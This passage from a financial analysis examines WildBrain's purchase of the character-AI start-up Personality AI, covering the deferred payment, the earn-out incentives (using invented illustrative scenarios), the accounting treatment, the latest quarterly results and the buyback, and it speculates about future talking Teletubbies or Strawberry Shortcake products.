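Both figures are correct. The closing cash, the deferred payment and the full earn-out add up to US$69 million, and the first million shares bring the total to just over US$70 million. The total exceeds US$70 million only if those shares are worth more than about C$1.38 each. The second million shares don't add to the total because they are a way of paying US$2 million already included in it.

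The Canadian Press labelled its figures as US dollars. Cartoon Brew used a plain dollar sign for both the purchase price and WildBrain's plan to invest $50 million to $100 million in growth, but the plan was in Canadian dollars. That is about US$36 million to US$72 million, so the maximum price would use almost all of the upper amount, although WildBrain would spread the payments over several years.

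### The deferred payment at two share prices

The sellers receive the US$2 million in August 2027 whether or not the business does well. WildBrain can use up to one million shares to pay part of it and must pay the rest in cash. WildBrain did not specify in its announcement how the parties will set the share price, such as by using one day's closing price or an average over several weeks.

At the August 2026 exchange rate, US$2 million is C$2.77 million. At C$1.25 a share, one million shares would be worth about US$0.90 million, and WildBrain would add US$1.10 million in cash. At C$1.95, the closing price on the day WildBrain published its annual results in September 2025, the shares would be worth US$1.41 million and the cash would fall to US$0.59 million. Above C$2.77, fewer than a million shares would cover the full US$2 million.

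The sellers get the same value in each case, whatever happens to WildBrain's share price before the payment date. After that, they bear the risk of a fall, because the six-month lock-up runs from the date of issue. If they received a million shares at C$1.95 and the price fell to C$1.47 before they could sell, they would lose C$480,000.

The limit of one million shares helps the existing shareholders. Without it, WildBrain could have paid the whole sum in shares, about 2.2 million at C$1.25 each.

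### The earn-out in three cases

The earn-out means WildBrain pays for growth only if it happens, which is useful when buyer and seller disagree about what a business is worth. Personality AI was at most 20 months old and had one well-known product, so its owners could reasonably have been more confident than WildBrain that it would grow fast.

WildBrain had used an earn-out before, when it bought the animation company House of Cool for C$5.25 million in cash, plus shares and up to C$6 million in earn-out payments, according to TBI Vision's *WildBrain closes $11.8m acquisition of animation firm House of Cool*. The uncertainty was much simpler in that deal because the payments depended on collecting tax credits that House of Cool had already earned, while the sellers of Personality AI have to find customers who may not exist yet.

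WildBrain did not publish the revenue targets, the maximum for each year or the formula, so every assumption in the following example is invented:

- The targets are US$15 million of revenue in 2027, US$30 million in 2028 and US$45 million in 2029.
- Reaching them earns the sellers US$10 million, US$18 million and US$28 million, which adds up to the real maximum of US$56 million.
- If revenue is between 70% and 100% of a year's target, the sellers get the same percentage of that year's payment. Below 70% they get nothing.
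- A quarter of revenue is profit.

| US$ million | Weak case | Middling case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027: revenue (payment) | 4 (0) | 12 (8.0) | 18 (10.0) |
| 2028: revenue (payment) | 6 (0) | 27 (16.2) | 36 (18.0) |
| 2029: revenue (payment) | 8 (0) | 27 (0) | 54 (28.0) |
| Total earn-out | 0 | 24.2 | 56.0 |
| Total price, with the fixed US$14.1 million | 14.1 | 38.3 | 70.1 |
| Profit over the three years | 4.5 | 16.5 | 27.0 |

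WildBrain does not earn back its money by the end of 2029 in any of the cases. If yearly profit then stayed at its 2029 level, WildBrain would break even in early 2033 in the middling and strong cases and in late 2034 in the weak one. The dates are close together because WildBrain pays more when the business does better. If it had instead paid the middling price of US$38.3 million at the start and then got the weak result, it would not have broken even until 2046.

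The delay also makes the earn-out cost less than its face value. If WildBrain made the three maximum payments early in 2028, 2029 and 2030, and could earn 10% a year (also an invented figure) on its money until then, the US$56 million would be worth about US$43 million in August 2026.

In the strong case, revenue in 2029 would be US$54 million, or about C$75 million, three times what all of WildBrain's licensing earned in the first quarter of 2026. The real targets may be lower, and WildBrain could then owe the full earn-out for a much smaller business. WildBrain forecasts adjusted EBITDA of C$28 million to C$32 million in fiscal 2027, according to Quartr's *WildBrain (WILD) investor relations material* (2026). The maximum earn-out is about two and a half years of the group's adjusted EBITDA at that level.

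### What revenue targets reward

Sellers often prefer a revenue target to a profit target because the buyer has less control over revenue. After a purchase, the buyer can charge the new division for office space, lawyers and a share of head-office salaries, which lowers its profit. Revenue is also easier to check against contracts and invoices.

The drawback is that the sellers get credit for a sale even if it loses money. If a toy maker pays Personality AI US$1 million for a talking character that costs US$1.2 million to build and run, WildBrain loses US$200,000, but the sellers are US$1 million closer to their target. This could easily happen with a character AI, because whoever sets the price has to guess the continuing cost of computing.

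Thresholds give the sellers more reason to chase unprofitable sales. In the middling case, they receive nothing for 2029 because revenue is only 60% of the target. Another US$4.5 million of sales would bring it to 70% and earn them US$19.6 million. They would gain from those sales even if the discount needed to win them was so steep that the company lost money. A sliding scale that started from the first dollar of revenue would avoid this jump in the payment, but WildBrain's reference to "achieving certain revenue targets" suggests at least one threshold.

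Revenue targets can also penalize caution. Suppose a talking character is due in October 2027, but testers find that it sometimes gives bad advice about medicines, and fixing it takes until February. The delay is good for children and probably for WildBrain, but it moves the Christmas sales out of 2027. The sellers, who would also be deciding whether the character was ready, could lose that year's payment.

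Revenue in the last four months of 2026 doesn't count toward any target, so the sellers would prefer a customer's first payment to come in January rather than December. WildBrain would prefer it in 2026, or at least before its financial year ends in June. Accounting rules limit how far anyone can shift revenue between periods, but managers can still choose when to press a customer to sign.

WildBrain can reduce these problems through the contract and ordinary management. It could require a minimum profit margin on each sale that counts toward the earn-out, give the final decision on safety to someone with no share in the earn-out, or extend a deadline when a launch is late for safety reasons. WildBrain published only a summary of the agreement, so it may have done some of this already.

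Another likely source of argument is whether payments inside the group count as revenue, such as when WildBrain orders a talking Teletubby from its new division. If they do, the sellers have a reason to want a high price from their own employer. If they don't, the sellers have little reason to work on WildBrain's characters before 2030. If a customer buys a licence and a talking character from WildBrain CPLG as a package, someone also has to decide how much of the fee belongs to Personality AI.

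### Goscha's new post

John Goscha became WildBrain's executive vice president for Personality AI and joined its executive leadership team. He reports directly to Josh Scherba, the chief executive, so he is outside the licensing division, whose agency is supposed to bring him customers. Hemmadi reported that 11 Personality AI employees were joining WildBrain, so the fixed price is about US$1.3 million per employee. With a team this small, the departure of two or three engineers would be a serious loss.

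WildBrain said it designed the agreement to align the interests of Personality AI's managers with those of its own shareholders. The shares do this directly, but at about US$1.1 million they are a small part of the price. The earn-out does this only to the extent that more revenue makes WildBrain more valuable. WildBrain did not disclose how much of the start-up Goscha owned, or whether he would lose any of the earn-out if he left before 2029. If he would keep all of it, the agreement gives him less reason to stay than its size suggests.

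### WildBrain's reasons and the risks

One of WildBrain's reasons for the purchase is the recurring revenue its management expects. That revenue depends on customers renewing, and the start-up could lose much of its income if Amazon or Hasbro decided not to. WildBrain warned that the purchase might harm relationships with customers and suppliers, which is a standard warning but a serious one for a business with so few of them.

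WildBrain also wants to give its agency, WildBrain CPLG, a new service to sell. The agency can now offer to build a talking version of a client's character, and the group would earn both the commission and the fee for building it. Dr. Seuss Enterprises or Rovio might find it convenient to deal with one company.

Clients hire an agent to find the best supplier on the best terms, but WildBrain CPLG now has a reason to recommend Personality AI. A careful client would ask for a competing offer from a company such as UG Labs or ElevenLabs. WildBrain would have to win some of these contracts on quality or price, so its client list guarantees less business than it appears to.

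WildBrain also hopes that children who talk with a character will want more of its programmes and toys, an effect it calls its "franchise flywheel". This is plausible, but WildBrain offered no figures from Hey Peppa Pig to support it. Extra toy royalties might not count as Personality AI's revenue, in which case the earn-out would not reward the sellers for them.

WildBrain's most specific promise is that the purchase should be "EBITDA accretive in fiscal 2027", meaning that it should add to WildBrain's EBITDA in the year to June 2027. WildBrain will own the start-up for about ten months of that year. A contribution of C$500,000 in that time would fulfil the promise, but at that rate WildBrain would need more than 30 years to match the fixed price. EBITDA also excludes the purchase price and the amortization of the acquired software. The promise is still informative, because many AI start-ups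 lose money and management evidently expects this one not to.

WildBrain also listed the usual risks of buying a company: unexpected costs, distracted managers, departing employees, and benefits that arrive late or never. It mentioned regulation in general terms, and within weeks California had enacted its ban on AI toys. WildBrain did not specifically mention that a character might say something harmful to a child, which may be the largest risk for a company that depends on parents' trust. The earn-out gives no protection against this, because if a talking character damaged the reputation of Teletubbies, WildBrain might avoid paying the earn-out but lose much more in toy sales.

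### No talking Teletubbies yet

WildBrain wrote that Personality AI extends its ability to make money from both "owned and partner IP". It did not announce an AI version of any character, including its own Teletubbies and Strawberry Shortcake, or name a device or launch date.

The only talking character in the announcement belongs to Hasbro, though some of the coverage could suggest otherwise. Manfredi's article opened with WildBrain's own brands under a photograph of the *Yo Gabba Gabba!* cast, and Broderick (2026), in *Canadian children's media company WildBrain purchases generative AI startup*, introduced the buyer through *Yo Gabba Gabba!* and *Johnny Test*. These are natural ways to explain who WildBrain is.

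Hemmadi also reported that WildBrain planned to develop similar products from its own characters. This is very likely true as a general intention, since WildBrain would have little reason to buy the technology and never use it on characters such as the Teletubbies. Cartoon Brew joked that, after the Peanuts sale, children would not be chatting with an AI Charlie Brown just yet. As a licensing agent for Peanuts, WildBrain could still propose the idea, but it would need the owners' agreement.

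### How investors and critics responded

WildBrain's shares were mostly flat on the day, according to Hemmadi. The news was out by late morning in Toronto, so investors had several hours to react before the close. If they had thought the whole fixed price was wasted, the shares should have fallen by about nine cents, or 6%. The flat price suggests that they thought the purchase was worth roughly what WildBrain paid, or that few of them noticed it. Investors also had new US tariffs of 50% on some Canadian goods to think about, although Toronto's main share index was up slightly that morning.

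Published analyst comments on the purchase are hard to find. Analysts had little basis for estimating the return on the deal, because WildBrain gave no revenue or profit figures for Personality AI. WildBrain's own forecasts were also still on hold in May, though it expected to resume them for fiscal 2027, according to Barchart's *WildBrain Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

Most news reports repeated the terms and WildBrain's safety claims. Cartoon Brew was the most critical and discussed the purchase alongside the botched Super Mario restorations. Hemmadi noted that other AI developers had faced lawsuits over their products' effects on young users. Neither reported a fault in Hey Peppa Pig.

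## WildBrain's results and plans since the purchase

WildBrain has published two sets of results since it bought Personality AI, and neither led with the start-up. The list of highlights in the annual results of 24 September 2026 began with the Peanuts sale, the repaid debt and the exit from television (WildBrain, 2026). Personality AI contributed nothing to the annual figures because the financial year had ended eight weeks before the purchase. The results for July to September, published on 12 November, were the first to include it. They put Strawberry Shortcake first, with two new series on WildBrain's own network and more licensing partners (WildBrain, 2026).

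The group figures for that quarter come from Quartr's *WildBrain Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), which software compiled from the company's report, analyst call and slides and which may contain errors. It doesn't give Personality AI's revenue, any new customers or an estimate of the earn-out's cost. The C$39.6 million loss it lists for the same quarter a year earlier is consistent with the pre-tax loss and tax charge in Google Finance's *WildBrain Ltd*. The summary reports that revenue rose 1% to C$58.3 million, but Google Finance lists C$58.6 million for the earlier quarter, which would imply a slight fall. WildBrain's own restated figure for that quarter, C$57.9 million, supports the rise.

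### The quarter to September

| C$ million, continuing operations | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Gross margin | 26.1 | 24.5 |
| Adjusted EBITDA, shareholders' part | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Net finance costs | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Net loss | 39.6 | 6.7 |
| Cash from operations | 14.1 | −13.9 |

Revenue rose by 1%, but adjusted EBITDA fell by half. Quartr attributes the lower gross margin to a larger share of production work, which costs more to deliver than licensing, and to marketing for the company's own brands. The marketing may bring in royalties later.

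The net loss was much smaller almost entirely because WildBrain repaid the debt. Finance costs fell by C$30.9 million, which accounts for about 94% of the improvement. Half of the earlier finance costs were a one-off C$16.0 million accounting loss from changing the terms of a loan. WildBrain's businesses earned less than they had a year before.

Personality AI was probably not the main cause of the C$2.1 million fall in adjusted EBITDA, since WildBrain owned it for only 38 of the quarter's 92 days. If each of the 11 employees who joined costs US$250,000 a year (an invented but generous figure), their pay for those days was about C$0.4 million, less than a fifth of the fall. Computing costs would add something, but Hey Peppa Pig was already on sale and presumably brought in some money.

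The quarter is also a poor guide to the rest of the year because licensing and advertising bring in more between October and December, and programme revenue depends on when WildBrain completes its work. The next results, due on 11 February 2027, will cover the Christmas season and the first full quarter with Personality AI.

### The forecast and Personality AI's possible share

In November, WildBrain maintained its fiscal 2027 forecast of C$270 million to C$295 million in revenue and C$28 million to C$32 million in adjusted EBITDA. The midpoints would be increases of about 15% and 44%, which implies fiscal 2026 revenue of roughly C$246 million and adjusted EBITDA of roughly C$21 million.

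After a weak first quarter, WildBrain needs another C$224 million of revenue and C$28 million of adjusted EBITDA by the end of June to reach the midpoints. That is about 19% more revenue and two-thirds more adjusted EBITDA than in the same nine months a year earlier. Revenue would have to average C$75 million a quarter, but Google Finance lists C$72.4 million for October to December 2025, even though that season favours licensing.

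To supply five per cent of the forecast revenue, Personality AI would have to bring in C$13.5 million to C$14.8 million, or about C$14.1 million at the midpoint. WildBrain will own the start-up for a little over ten months of the financial year, so it would need sales of about US$1 million a month. That is US$12 million a year, or US$1.1 million for each of its 11 employees. If Amazon paid US$1 a month (another invented figure) for each child who used Hey Peppa Pig, a million children would have to use it every month.

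Personality AI's yearly sales are probably well below US$12 million. At that level, WildBrain's fixed price of US$14.1 million would be only 1.2 times yearly sales, which is cheap for a growing software company. If the fixed price were three times yearly sales, the start-up would have sales of US$4.7 million a year and supply about 2% of the group's forecast revenue. Both estimates are uncertain because the sellers may have accepted a low fixed price in return for the chance of a large earn-out.

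The forecast growth suggests the same. Revenue has to rise by about C$37 million, and a business that supplied C$14.1 million would account for nearly two-fifths of the increase. The company would probably mention such a large contribution when explaining its forecast, but Quartr mentions licensing, advertising and production schedules instead.

WildBrain needs far less revenue to keep its promise that the purchase will add to EBITDA in fiscal 2027. On the invented payroll figure, the 11 employees cost about C$3.2 million from the purchase to the end of June. Personality AI would start to add to EBITDA once its revenue covered that amount plus computing and other running costs. If those other costs came to C$1 million, it would need C$4.2 million in revenue, or 1.5% of the group's forecast revenue.

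Even then, outsiders may find it hard to check. None of the company's three divisions explicitly includes Goscha's business. WildBrain could add its sales to the licensing line, which brought in C$25.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. Each C$1 million of Personality AI revenue in a quarter would then raise licensing growth by about four percentage points, even if no existing brand sold more. Readers of the February results will need to know how much of any licensing growth came from the purchase.

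WildBrain also expects adjusted EBITDA to reach about C$60 million by fiscal 2029, roughly double the midpoint of its forecast for this year. In the strong hypothetical earn-out case, Personality AI would earn about C$16 million that year, about half of the planned increase. In the weak case, it would earn C$2.4 million, and WildBrain's older businesses and cost savings would have to supply nearly all of the increase.

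### How the purchase enters the accounts

Under international accounting standards, which WildBrain follows, a buyer first adds up what it paid, including an estimate of the earn-out, which it may never have to pay. It then values what it received, such as software and customer contracts, and subtracts any debts it took on. It records the rest of the price as goodwill, an asset that covers everything it can't value separately, including the skills of the staff and the customers it hopes to gain.

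The sellers would receive nothing more in the weak case, US$24.2 million in the middling case and US$56 million in the strong case. If WildBrain gave these cases chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted average would be US$12.9 million. WildBrain would record somewhat less, because it discounts payments that are years away. Without that discount, adding the fixed US$14.1 million gives a recorded price of US$27.0 million. If the software and contracts were worth US$10 million, goodwill would be US$17.0 million.

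WildBrain would amortize the software over several years but not the goodwill. It would test the goodwill's value every year and write it down if the business did worse than expected.

The earn-out estimate is the most informative of these numbers because it puts a figure on management's private expectations, and auditors examine that figure at the end of the year. An estimate close to zero would mean that management expects the sellers to miss their targets, while one near US$43 million, roughly the present value of the maximum payment, would mean that it expects them to meet nearly all their targets. An estimate in between is harder to interpret. For example, about US$11 million could mean a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum or near certainty of paying a quarter of it.

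Later changes to the estimate can make WildBrain's profit misleading, because the company would report a loss if Personality AI did better than expected. WildBrain has to revise the estimate at each reporting date and record the difference as a gain or loss. If Personality AI won several large customers, management might change the chances to 30%, 40% and 30%. The average payment would rise to US$26.5 million, and WildBrain would report a loss of about C$19 million, nearly three times its net loss for the September quarter. If the customers left instead, the estimate would fall and WildBrain would report a gain. Adjusted EBITDA would probably leave out both, since companies usually exclude such revaluations.

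The accounting treatment also depends on whether Goscha or other sellers lose their earn-out if they resign, which WildBrain has not made public. If they do, accountants treat the payments as wages for future work rather than part of the price. WildBrain would then record them as an expense over the years in which the sellers earn them, and the initial estimate and goodwill would both be smaller.

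### C$30 million of investment

WildBrain expects negative free cash flow in fiscal 2027 because it plans to invest about C$30 million, roughly equal to the adjusted EBITDA it expects for the year. It expects free cash flow to be positive before that investment. Free cash flow is roughly the cash left after running costs and investment, but WildBrain recently changed its definition, so the new figures may not be comparable with older ones.

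Quartr gives no breakdown of the C$30 million, so Personality AI's share is unknown. The start-up has to compete for it with the six back-office technology projects that Gawne described in May and probably with new programmes. It is also unclear whether the sum includes the C$15.2 million that WildBrain paid at closing, though companies usually leave acquisitions out of free cash flow. If WildBrain did include it, the purchase has already used about half of the year's budget.

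A team of 11 could grow quickly with a small part of the money. At the invented payroll figure, C$3 million a year would pay for almost nine more engineers, speech specialists or safety testers. The cost of running conversations, which grows with use, is harder to budget for.

WildBrain can afford the purchase for now. The closing payment and the cash used in operations in the September quarter total about C$29 million, around a quarter of the cash the company held at the end of March. The larger payments come in fiscal 2028. The sellers' deferred US$2 million is due in August 2027, and the first earn-out payment would probably follow in early 2028.

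### The share buyback

The company also bought back some of its own shares. On 6 November WildBrain (2026) announced the final results of a substantial issuer bid, the Canadian term for a formal offer to buy back shares from all holders. The bid was separate from the routine purchases on the stock exchange that Gawne had discussed in May.

A buyback divides the same profits among fewer shares. On 22 September Google Finance listed WildBrain's shares at C$1.55, about 5% above their price on the day of the purchase, with 212.3 million in issue. At that price, the C$15.2 million that went to Personality AI's sellers at closing would have bought 9.8 million shares, raising adjusted EBITDA per remaining share by almost 5%.

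To raise adjusted EBITDA per share as much as the buyback would have, Personality AI has to add about C$1.5 million a year to the C$30 million at the midpoint of the forecast. The million new shares raise that to about C$1.6 million, and the deferred payment and any earn-out raise it further. WildBrain promised much less, only that the purchase would add to EBITDA. If Personality AI earned C$500,000 a year, WildBrain would keep that promise, but the buyback would have given shareholders more adjusted EBITDA per share.

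The buyback is better than the purchase in the short run because it works immediately and involves almost no risk. The case for the purchase depends on whether Personality AI can grow after fiscal 2027, when it has to find customers beyond Amazon and Hasbro.

### New characters

WildBrain does not appear to have announced a new AI character or any change to Hey Peppa Pig since August. Three months is a short time to negotiate rights, record a voice and test a character with small children, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

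The Teletubbies' 30th anniversary in 2027 looks like a natural occasion for the first one. In its May call with analysts, before the purchase, WildBrain (2026) said the brand was gaining attention ahead of the anniversary. The BBC first broadcast the show in March 1997, so the anniversary falls seven months after the purchase. Personality AI built Hey Peppa Pig in a year at most, so a launch later in 2027 is more realistic than one in March.

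The Teletubbies are an odd choice for a product built on a large language model. They speak to toddlers in baby talk, a few words at a time, so a Tinky Winky who explained things in full sentences would be out of character. A good Teletubby might only need to recognize a word such as "again" and repeat a song, which a designer could do with recorded phrases. That would be safer and cheaper to run, but it would make little use of the technology that WildBrain bought.

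Strawberry Shortcake suits the technology better. She talks normally, and Barchart reported that WildBrain planned 38 new episodes for 2026, dubbed into nine languages. The scripts could supply approved text for a knowledge base, and the actors could record for a synthetic voice if they agreed. One of the new series is a baking show, so she could talk a child through a recipe. She would also have to answer questions about ovens and knives, the kind of household danger that several AI toys handled badly in tests.

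Strawberry Shortcake also has a toy partner, Jazwares, that could make a talking doll. WildBrain told analysts that Jazwares' new Strawberry Shortcake range was among the best sellers in its category at Walmart. But the state bans and Amazon's removals would make a talking doll hard to sell. A tablet or phone version would be easier to sell and closer to what Personality AI has already made.
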